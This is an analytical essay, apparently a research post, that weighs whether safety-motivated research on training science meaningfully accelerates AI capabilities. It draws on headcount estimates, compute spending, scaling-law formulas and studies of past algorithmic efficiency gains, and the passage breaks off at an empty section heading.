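# The argument that safety researchers' work on training science adds little to AI capabilities

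## The claim, the reply, and what "negligible" can mean

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A training algorithm sets them by repeatedly showing the network examples, measuring its error, and adjusting the parameters to reduce that error. Engineers know this procedure exactly because they wrote it, but they cannot predict what a network will learn from it. Training science is the attempt to understand training well enough to make such predictions. Its practitioners study training dynamics (how a network changes from step to step), generalization (why it performs well on examples it has never seen), optimizers (the rules for adjusting the parameters) and the structures that form inside a model during training. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a proper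 theory is emerging. They also write that theory so far plays little part in everyday practice, and that engineers found most of their methods by trial and error.

Some people work on training science because they worry about the risks of stronger AI, but their results may also help companies build it. A common defence is that this work has a negligible effect on capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do as distinct from whether they do what people want. Safety-motivated researchers are few, and the frontier labs, which train the most capable models, have far more staff and money. The usual reply is that good ideas are scarcer than staff or money, and that one published idea can reach every lab at once.

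### Why one finding can serve both purposes

Suppose a researcher discovers a measurement that jumps during training when a model picks up a new skill. A safety team could watch for the jump and halt the run if the skill is dangerous. An engineer at a company could use the same jump just as well to learn which data taught the model mathematics, and then buy more of that data.

Real research programmes come close to this. Timaeus, a research group started in 2023, wrote in *Announcing Timaeus* that it aimed to detect abrupt transitions during training, and hoped this would lead to evaluation tools that prevent dangerous capabilities from developing. The group also acknowledged there that fundamental progress in its field could speed up AI capabilities in the medium term.

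Scaling laws are a second case, and a more consequential one. Compute is the computing power that goes into training models and running experiments. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its compute. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the error, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training data, and E a floor that no amount of either can get below. Researchers train a range of small models, fit the constants, and extrapolate to a model that nobody has built yet. Training compute grows roughly with N times D, so the formula also gives the best way to split a fixed budget between a bigger model and more data. A company wants that split because it saves money. A safety team wants the extrapolation because it gives some warning of how strong the next model will be, though a forecast of average error is a poor guide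 to any particular dangerous skill.

The same curves provide a unit for measuring improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. If a new method reaches the old method's performance with half the compute, its gain is 2.

Simon and colleagues are open about the theory's use for both capabilities and safety. In a single sentence, they list less trial-and-error tuning and rigorous foundations for safety work among its aims.

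The term "capabilities externality" comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022). Some ways of raising a model's score on a safety measure also make the model more capable in general, and the term refers to this side effect. The paper's examples include training on user preferences, since users prefer smarter models, and making models more truthful by making them more accurate. It recommends that researchers measure both safety and general capabilities and report them together.

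Their test applies to a method and ignores what the rest of the world is doing. A technique can have a large externality in this sense and still not change the pace of AI, if other labs were about to find it anyway. The argument over training science is about the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work.

### Christiano's argument

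Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Critics in the safety community later argued that this work had made AI more useful and profitable, and so had hastened the arrival of dangerous AI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) responded mostly with points about RLHF itself, but he also wrote that he expected, more generally, that "incidental capabilities progress from safety research is a small part of total progress". He gave three reasons.

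**Safety researchers are few.** If everyone in AI contributed equally, a group's share of progress would equal its share of the people.

**They are not trying to accelerate AI.** People with another aim should each add less to capabilities than people who work on capabilities full-time. A commenter on a related post argued that getting more out of the standard training algorithm is hard, that many people are trying, and that work with another purpose is unlikely to do it by accident. This premise fits training science awkwardly, because safety-motivated researchers in the field study the process that the labs want to improve, even though they don't share the labs' goal. Some people in AI safety even want safety work to improve models. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* included a call for safety techniques so good that everyone would adopt them because they make models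 better.

**Each extra researcher adds less than the last.** Two teams that run the same experiment produce only one result. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that a factory that doubles its inputs can at least double its output, whereas a second copy of an idea is worth almost nothing. Economists often model the pace of progress as proportional to R^λ, where R is research effort and λ is between 0 and 1, so adding 1% to R adds about λ% to the pace.

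The three discounts multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that safety-motivated people make up 1% of all AI researchers, that each adds a fifth as much to capabilities as a colleague at a lab, and that λ is one half. Their work then raises the pace of progress by about 1% × 1/5 × 1/2, or 0.1%. The answer would still look small if any of the inputs were off by a factor of two or three, which is a large part of the argument's appeal.

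But the argument only sets an expectation before the details of a case are examined. Christiano wrote that those details can overturn the expectation, and complained only that his critics mostly failed to engage with them realistically. He separately claimed that others would have developed RLHF before long anyway. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a direct reply, disputes this. It argues that few machine learning researchers work at the cutting edge and that market pressure on them was weak before ChatGPT, so an easy idea can go undiscovered. Whether the three premises hold does not depend on this dispute, which is about whether others would have done the same work.

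### The reply

Christiano treats research as effort, measured in person-years. His opponents think of it as a supply of ideas. If they are right, headcounts and budgets measure the wrong thing.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote several of the field's most influential papers, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that AI now has more companies than ideas. He added that no experiment in the original paper on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used more than 64 processors from 2017, which he equated with about two current ones. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that the transformer became standard only after people tested it at increasingly large scales, and Sutskever agreed. So a small group can have an idea, but confirming it takes a great deal of compute, and publication gets the idea to people who have that compute.

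The value of ideas is also heavy-tailed, meaning that a few of them account for most of the total. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 91% of the efficiency gains it measured to two innovations. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) discuss interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes internally, which is closely related to training science. They infer from the heavy tail that a researcher who has published five minor findings without harm has learned very little about what a major one would do.

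A published finding can also spread well beyond the group that produced it. If it cuts the cost of training by 5%, every company that adopts it saves 5% of its own training budget, regardless of how many people did the original work. Once the finding is public, no one can take it back. Frontier labs keep many of their own ideas private, as Sutskever did when he declined to describe one of his on the same podcast. An openly published finding from a safety group may therefore spread further than an equally good one from inside a lab.

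Steiner (2023), in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, also disputes the headcount, because a researcher does not compete with everybody in AI. Steiner counted about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning at ICML 2022, a leading machine learning conference, so one high-quality paper would be about a fiftieth of that subfield. People who take superintelligent AI seriously also choose questions that bear on it, which most researchers do not. After allowing for this, Steiner guesses that the effective crowd is about ten. This reasoning also weakens the premise about diminishing returns, since crowding has little effect on someone whose question hardly anyone else is working on.

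Heavy tails support the reply less than they first appear to, because they don't by themselves raise a group's expected effect above its share of the research. In a lottery with very lopsided prizes, a group that holds 1% of the tickets still has 1% of the expected winnings, though it will almost always win nothing and very occasionally win something enormous. For a research group's expected effect to exceed its share, its projects must be more promising than average, as Steiner believes, or its results must spread more widely than other people's, as they might if labs keep theirs secret. Most of the disagreement with Christiano is about whether either condition holds for training science.

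### Three quantities under one word

People who agreed on all of this could still disagree about "negligible", because they use the word for different quantities. They may mean the fraction of all capabilities progress that came from the work, how many days sooner a given level of capability arrives because of it, or how much harm the work does compared with its benefit to safety.

Share and acceleration are easy to confuse because each can be calculated from the other once the period is known. If some work speeds up progress by a fraction f for a time T, the acceleration is roughly f × T. For example, a discovery might make progress 10% faster for a single month, after which everyone would have had it anyway. It would account for a noticeable share of that month's progress and bring later systems forward by three days. Work that made progress 0.3% faster for ten years would bring later systems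 forward by eleven days, even though its share of progress would be too small to notice.

Whether three days is a small number is open to dispute. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that in November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the six-week delay "very substantial". Yet Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates from a model that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Christiano guessed that his own years of work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI by "a few days", and described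 this as in some sense a big acceleration but not a major harm. Anyone who values Anthropic's delay because it postpones dangerous capabilities by a few days has some reason to count the days by which a paper brings them forward.

Comparing the harm with the safety benefits can give a different answer from both of the other measures. Suppose a study of training brought advanced AI forward by a month and also produced a reliable test for whether a model is deceiving its developers. Neither its share nor its acceleration would be negligible, but many people would still think the harm small beside the benefit. A paper that brings AI forward by an hour and adds nothing to what people know about safety has a negligible share and acceleration, yet it does more harm than good. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to judge their work by this balance between safety and capabilities, and a defence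 that cites only staff numbers does not address it.

Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that interpretability helps capabilities roughly in proportion to how much it helps safety, because both depend on how well researchers understand the network. If so, the fact that it hasn't had large effects on capabilities so far may show only that the research is not yet good enough to help anyone. This may also be true of training science, in which case the best evidence that its share is small is also evidence that it has little benefit.

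### One researcher, one group, the whole field

Safety researchers can also have a large combined effect on capabilities even if each one's effect is negligible. In the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, one reader doubted that even a widely read independent writer on AI had explained 0.1% of the variance in capabilities. Another replied that almost no individual does, but that norms about what the field publishes could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%. Both figures are guesses, but they are compatible, since a thousand people who each contribute 0.01% together contribute 10%. Most engineers at frontier labs could just as truthfully say that AI would arrive on nearly the same day without their own work.

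A group's effect is harder to judge because its members' results are not independent. They share a method and an assumption about what matters. If the method makes training much cheaper, a series of their papers will become useful to the labs at once, but if it doesn't, probably none of them will. Multiplying an average researcher's effect by the size of the group therefore gives a fair estimate of the average outcome but hides how much the outcome could vary.

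Christiano's expectation is about safety research as a whole. If the field adds little to capabilities, the typical researcher in it adds even less. But a researcher who correctly judges their own effect to be tiny has learned almost nothing about the field's. If the impact of ideas is heavy-tailed, a single colleague may account for most of the field's effect.

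## How small the safety groups are, and what that implies for speed

Christiano's premise that safety researchers are few is the easiest of the three to check, because it only requires counting people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) found 67 active organisations doing technical AI safety research and estimated that they employ the equivalent of 604 full-time staff. Another 500 or so people work on policy, governance and advocacy.

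Very few of the 604 study training. The author's table lists 8 people at Timaeus and 2 at Simplex, which studies the structures that form inside networks as they learn to predict. It also lists 5 at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains language models and releases them for others to study, bringing the total to 15. Universities and the labs themselves employ more, but the table doesn't show how many, because categories such as "interpretability" and "LLM safety" don't separate training science from related fields.

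All of these counts are rough estimates. The author looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then chose a number by intuition. The counts mostly leave out people who spend only some of their time on safety. The table lists 30 people on Google DeepMind's safety team, but one commenter thought it had more than 40.

Another commenter noticed that the author's revisions kept raising the figures for past years. The 2022 version of the survey lists fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 version lists more than 100 for the same year. If the author tends to discover people years after they start, the commenter reasoned, the true figure is probably 50–100% higher than the newest count of 604, or about 900 to 1,200. The author replied that a change of method might explain some of the revision. The 2025 version gives every organisation its present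 headcount for each year since its founding, so it lists 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year it started. This inflates the figures for past years but doesn't account for the people the survey missed, so 604 is more likely too low than too high.

The same shortcut makes the field's growth look slower than it was. The author's fitted curve rises by 21% a year. Going from the 300 people in the 2022 survey to 604 three years later requires growth of 26% a year, although part of that increase is people the author had missed in 2022. A commenter compared the 21% with data suggesting that the number of capabilities researchers grows by 30–40% a year. At those rates, safety research would halve relative to capabilities research every five to ten years.

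### What the labs have

Good counts of capabilities researchers are harder to find. The best recent source on a frontier lab's resources is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator in October before the company sold shares to the public. Press coverage of the filing gives no figure for research staff, but the total number of employees can be estimated from it. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts revenue per employee at $6.6 million. Anthropic took in roughly $35 billion over the twelve months to September, so it had about 5,300 to 5,500 employees, including lawyers and sales staff.

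Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. Anthropic's staff has multiplied about eighteenfold in roughly three years. Capabilities research as a whole may be growing at a rate of 30–40%, but Anthropic has grown much faster than that.

The gap in compute is even wider. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). That is more than $3 million per employee per year. At the same rate, a group of eight would spend about $26 million a year.

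Anthropic has also promised to buy much more compute. Fried cites $637 billion in commitments, while Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, both put the total at about $800 billion. Payments to one supplier, SpaceX, could reach $3.1 billion a month, twice the whole company's average monthly compute spending in early 2026.

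Anthropic's published compute expense covers both training models and running them for customers, and nobody outside the company knows the split. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that labs disclose it, and illustrates the idea with an invented lab that puts 64% of its compute into capabilities research, 19% into serving customers and 4% into research for other purposes, including safety. If Anthropic's spending followed that pattern, about $5.7 billion of its half-year bill went on capabilities research and $360 million on research for other purposes. A lab's safety team may be outnumbered by its colleagues and still have far more compute than any nonprofit.

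A good part of the safety field works at the labs, which matters for the headcount argument. The survey lists 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, or about 15% of the total. These researchers add to the number of safety researchers whose work could help capabilities, and each probably matters more than one outside the labs. They can test ideas on the company's own models, and its engineers can use the results without waiting for a paper. "Tiny groups next to enormous labs" fairly describes Timaeus, but not a safety team that works inside one of those labs and draws on its budget.

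### From a share of the people to a gain in speed

Headcounts alone don't tell anyone how much sooner a given level of AI arrives. To get from one to the other, let N be the number of people doing capabilities research and n the number in the safety group. Let e be the usefulness of the group's work to capabilities, per person, compared with the work of an average lab researcher. If e is 0.1, then ten people in the group do as much for capabilities as one person at a lab. The group raises total research effort from N to N + e·n, and if the pace of progress is proportional to effort raised to the power λ, the pace goes up by a factor of

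(1 + e·n/N)^λ ≈ 1 + λ·e·n/N

The approximation is good when e·n is much smaller than N. Multiplying the gain, λ·e·n/N, by the length of a year gives the acceleration from a year of the group's work.

Setting n to 30, double the 15 people above, allows for undercounting. If N is 10,000, λ is 0.5 and e is 0.1, the gain is 0.5 × 0.1 × 30/10,000, or 0.015%, which is 1.3 hours in a year. If the group's members were as useful to capabilities as lab researchers and nobody's work overlapped with anyone else's, e and λ would both be 1 and the gain would be 1.1 days.

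All four inputs in that example are assumptions. Nobody has measured e, and N is a guess at the combined research staff of the frontier labs, informed by the fact that one of them has over 5,000 employees, including non-researchers. The table shows how much the answer changes with the inputs.

| Who | n | N | λ | e | Gain in pace | Acceleration per year of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, Simplex and EleutherAI | 15 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0075% | 39 minutes |
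| The same groups, doubled | 30 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.015% | 1.3 hours |
| With fewer lab researchers | 30 | 3,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05% | 4.4 hours |
| No discounts | 30 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.3% | 1.1 days |
| All technical safety staff | 604 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3% | 1.1 days |
| All technical safety staff, no discounts | 604 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 6% | 22 days |

For the small groups, the estimated speedup is about a day or less, and most of the plausible settings give hours or minutes. The last row gives three weeks per year, which few people would call negligible. That figure assumes that someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour adds as much to capabilities as someone whose job is to improve them, which is hard to believe. But it shows that the estimates for safety research as a whole are low mostly because of the discounts. For training science, the estimate is low mainly because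 there are so few safety-motivated researchers, a few dozen at most.

The value of e is the most contentious, and 0.1 may be too low for people who study training itself. Raising it to 0.5 for the 30 researchers gives 6.6 hours a year.

### Duplication of effort

Duplicated work produces an exponent like λ. Suppose there are ten experiments worth running, and each team chooses one at random without knowing what the others chose. One team produces one result. Two teams produce 1.9 different results on average, because they choose the same experiment one time in ten. Ten teams produce 6.5, and twenty produce 8.8. Going from one team to two nearly doubles the output, while going from ten to twenty raises it by only 35%, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.43.

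In this toy case, λ is close to 1 when there are many more questions than teams, and it falls as the field gets crowded. A single λ for all of AI therefore averages over crowded and empty subjects, and the estimate for a safety group working on a question nobody else has taken up should use a value near 1. This is another form of Steiner's objection to the headcount. If the starting value was one half, the correction at most doubles the estimated effect of a group of 30.

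Economists have tried to estimate something like λ from patents. In a 1993 paper, Samuel Kortum gave a range of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for the percentage by which patents rise when research spending rises by 1%. A value of 0.5 is towards the upper end of that range. Patents are a poor proxy for ideas in machine learning, where companies often protect methods by keeping them secret, so the range shows little more than that 0.5 isn't an unusual choice.

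### When some of the researchers are AI agents

These headcounts leave out AI, which now supplies a good deal of labs' research effort. Between August and October 2026, a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team had access to internal data on training and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's progress at about twice its earlier pace. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

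*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. But Anthropic itself told investors that it "may imminently meet" its internal threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress to be twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed that threshold.

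In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translate METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They stress that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive, and the formula helps explain why. With λ at one half, progress goes 1.7 times as fast only if research effort is 2.9 times as large, as if Anthropic had almost tripled its research staff.

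If every frontier lab had the same help and the safety groups had none, N in the example would rise from 10,000 to the equivalent of about 29,000 people, and the effect of the 30 researchers would fall from 1.3 hours a year to under half an hour. But the safety groups use AI agents too, and if agents multiplied everyone's output equally, the ratio wouldn't change. Agents probably help the labs more, because the labs have stronger unreleased models and far more computing power to run them on. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the labs' advantage in compute at about 10,000 to one. That figure is offhand, but even a much smaller advantage would mean that human headcounts overstate what a small outside group contributes.

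A safety group's finding also saves the labs less time as they speed up. If the labs double their pace, an improvement that would have taken them a month to find takes two weeks, so getting it from a safety group saves them two weeks instead of a month.

### Comparison with a six-week delay

Hours and days per year are hard to judge without a comparison. Anthropic's six-week delay is a useful one because Lifland's estimate of its effect, two to three days, comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models AI progress.

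The effect is that small partly because Anthropic stopped so little. Its researchers continue their experiments during the delay and will have the results when the run begins in January. The group's model gives far longer delays for a different measure that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that applying this wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model and got a delay of 37 days for superintelligence. In these models, delaying the use of AI for research slows progress much more than delaying one training run.

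The 30 researchers in the example bring AI forward by 1.3 hours per year. At that rate, they would need about 40 years to bring it forward by as much as Anthropic's six-week delay set it back. With no discounts, they would need two or three years.

The delay also provides a rough test of the formula. Suppose that Anthropic accounted for a quarter of all frontier research and had stopped everything for 42 days. With λ at one half, the pace during those weeks would have been √0.75, or 87%, of normal, and the world would have lost 5.6 days. The AI Futures Project's estimate of two to three days for a much milder measure is compatible with this. The support is weak, because a different guess at Anthropic's share would change the 5.6 days considerably, and the project's estimate is the median of a model with wide uncertainty.

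### Where the calculation goes wrong

Multiplying headcount by an average, as the formula does, is a poor way to estimate a research group's output, because a few findings account for most of the value. A commenter on the field survey gave two extreme examples of how many people a problem can take: about 400,000 for the Apollo programme and one, Newton, for the law of universal gravitation. Headcount would have been a good guide to progress on the Moon landing but no help in predicting progress on gravitation.

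According to the formula, for 30 people to speed up AI by two to three days in a year, with N at 10,000 and λ at one half, e would have to be between about 3.7 and 5.5. Each person would have to contribute as much to capabilities as four or five researchers at a frontier lab. That is implausible as an average over many years and many groups of people who are trying to do something else, but it is quite possible for one group in one year, since a single good result could be enough. A critic who thinks that training science is dangerous has to believe either that such results come often or that a single one would have a very large effect.

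The formula also pools all the labs' researchers, as if everyone could use everyone's results. If labs keep their findings private, each can use only its own staff's work and what others publish. For a lab with 2,000 researchers, the 30 outsiders are then 1.5% of the available people instead of 0.3%, and the same discounts give a speedup of 6.6 hours a year instead of 1.3.

The formula also leaves out compute. It implicitly assumes that each safety researcher brings as much compute as a lab researcher has, or that extra people can make up for missing compute. A simple fix is to model research effort as L^a · C^(1−a), where L is the number of people, C is the compute available for experiments and a is between 0 and 1. A group that adds people but almost no compute then raises the pace by λ·a·e·n/N. If a is one half, the 1.3 hours become about 40 minutes.

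Even in that version, people and compute can substitute for each other fairly freely. If they can't, and labs already have more ideas than they have the compute to test, then 30 more people with ideas add almost nothing. But a finding that reduced the compute needed for experiments or training runs would be very valuable to those labs, however few people produced it, and a better understanding of training might lead to such findings. Whether the headcount overstates or understates the effect therefore depends on what the labs are short of.

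## Whether ideas or compute limit progress

Some of the best evidence on whether frontier labs are short of ideas or compute comes from attempts to identify what caused past improvements in training.

### What a better method is worth

The compute-equivalent gain measures how much a single idea reduces the compute needed for training. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write it as a function, f(C), of the compute C that the old method uses, because some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. If f is 2 at every scale, the new method halves the compute needed by both a student and a frontier lab. If f grows with C, the method may save little compute in the student's experiment but most of the compute in the lab's training run.

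A gain also translates into days. The compute budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates of how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability, and apart from one for small models these run from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year. Bigger budgets and better methods together therefore multiply effective compute by a factor G of between 10 and 41 a year, and a method with gain g brings a given level of capability forward by

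365 × ln g / ln G days

A method that makes training 10% more efficient is worth 9 to 15 days of progress, and one that makes it 1% more efficient is worth 1 to 1.5 days. The headcount estimate of 1.3 hours a year for 30 safety-motivated researchers therefore corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 0.05% a year. If such a group found a 1% improvement each year, its contribution would be roughly twenty times the headcount estimate. The conversion gives an upper limit because it assumes that nobody else would have found the improvement.

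### Where the efficiency gains came from

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of published language models and estimated that better methods had reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Their analysis doesn't show which ideas produced the reduction. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the estimate may be about ten times too high, because compute and measured efficiency rose together in the data.

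Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the gain by experiment. They began with ablations, in which they replaced one component of a network with an older version, retrained the network, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. They tested the optimizer, the schedule for the size of each adjustment, the way the network represents word order, and a few other parts. Most changes gave less than a 2-fold gain, and the choice of schedule hardly mattered. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but some of them evidently overlap, because a network with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of language model that preceded the transformer.

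Published estimates for improvements the team couldn't test, such as better data, bring the total to about 76-fold. Ho's figure is almost 300 times larger.

The team then asked whether some improvements grow with scale. They trained LSTMs, modern transformers and old-fashioned transformers in a range of small sizes, and fitted a curve to each family:

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

Here L is the model's error and 1.9 is their estimate of the error that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for the old-fashioned transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Setting the LSTM's error equal to the modern transformer's and solving for compute shows that the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. Every tenfold increase in C nearly doubles the advantage. In the team's own runs, the transformer was 7.9 times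 as efficient at a high error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one.

The two transformers have almost the same scaling exponent. Years of refinements after 2017 reduced the compute needed to train transformers by a roughly constant factor but did little to change how they improve with scale.

When the team extended the curves to the compute of a 2023 frontier model, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain:

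| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated using logarithms because the gains multiply. Two changes make up 88% of the total, slightly below the 91% in an earlier account of the work. But for a small run of 10^16 operations, better methods may have given only about a 20-fold gain over the whole period, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years.

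### Chinchilla

The rebalancing in the table is a result in training science. Scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 implied that a lab with more compute should use most of it to make the model bigger. With 100 times the compute, their formula makes the model 29 times as large and increases its training data only 3.5-fold. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and training data should grow about equally, roughly tenfold each. They tested this with a model called Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's earlier Gopher and four times as much training data. Chinchilla used the same amount of training compute as Gopher and performed better.

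A lab could adopt the new rule without inventing anything, by training smaller models on more text. The gain grows with the size of the training run. It is 3.7-fold at about 10^22 operations, and the same formula gives about 18-fold at 10^24 for a lab still following the old rule at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues note that nobody knows which rule many developers were using, so the 3.7-fold figure is a potential gain and may overstate the actual one. At the exchange rate above, a 3.7-fold gain is worth four to seven months.

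Finding the new rule was expensive. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and over 16 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). Few groups outside the large labs could have paid for that in 2022. Ideas and compute are hard to separate in this case, because the idea, a different split of the same budget, can be stated in one sentence, but the evidence for it came from all those runs.

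### How far to trust the 3,360

The largest transformer in Gundlach's scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that run took about 2 × 10^17 operations, so compute at the 2023 frontier was more than 50,000 times greater. If the true gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two big changes account for most of the gain at both ends of that range.

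The new experiments used small models, which is a reason for caution because later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the models in his study. The team may also have tuned its LSTMs badly, since hardly anyone has studied how to scale them. The experiments exclude everything after 2023, including the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models.

Still, the result gives some support to both sides of the argument. Those who think ideas matter most can point out that two ideas accounted for nearly all of the gain, and that one of them came from studying training. The many small refinements, which a large staff is good at producing, added little. On the other hand, only a developer with a frontier budget could get a 352-fold gain, and other labs got far less from the same published paper. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better methods have helped the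 largest developers most.

They also warn that an improvement of this kind can look modest in a small test, which makes it hard to spot without a lot of compute. But their own work suggests that it can be spotted with less. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, processors that Nvidia introduced in 2017, and the difference in exponents was already visible. A group the size of Timaeus could run such a test, but it couldn't check that the curve stays straight for another factor of 50,000, which a lab would want to know before spending a billion dollars.

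### Can researchers stand in for experiments?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is economists' measure of how easily one input can replace another. Here the inputs are researchers and the compute they use for experiments. When σ is above 1, a lab that can't get more compute can make up for it by adding researchers, who might design better experiments or skip the hopeless ones. When σ is below 1, extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do. At 0, more of one input adds nothing without more of the other, as with drivers and cars.

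The next table shows how total research effort changes when a lab hires more people but its compute stays fixed. It uses the standard formula for combining two inputs and gives both equal weight.

| σ | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | No limit |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

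Economists want to know the value of σ because it strongly affects forecasts in which AI agents multiply the research workforce many times over. It matters much less when only a few dozen people are added. Adding 30 researchers to 10,000 raises effort by about 0.15% in each of the first three rows, and only a σ very close to 0 changes that.

For a small group, the weight on labour matters more. If labs spend their money efficiently, this weight equals labour's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. The headcount formula assumes a weight of a half. Using a third instead lowers the group's effect from 40 minutes a year to 26.

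The main attempt to measure σ is Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine how each lab's ratio of compute to staff changed with the relative price of the two. They estimated σ at 2.58 when they counted raw compute as the input, and at −0.10 when they counted experiments close to the size of the lab's best model. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

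The estimates differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, labs shifted their spending towards it, as they would if compute could replace people. But frontier models grew so fast that experiments near their size became more expensive, and labs paid for them anyway, which is consistent with those experiments being essential.

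Neither estimate of σ deserves much confidence. The study has 27 observations, one per lab per year, and its headcounts include people who aren't researchers. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. That ratio comes from a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, though the two figures may define training differently. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if it were off by the same factor for every lab and year, but if the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be badly off. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this, and add that the second estimate is especially sensitive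 to such changes because their assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant.

More recent work hasn't settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with others, describes their earlier findings as inconclusive. It suggests that labs randomly vary each team's staff and compute and measure what the team achieves. As a much cheaper alternative, it suggests asking managers what they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research in detail but leaves out experimental compute, which it acknowledges could be a bottleneck.

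### Training science as a way to save experiments

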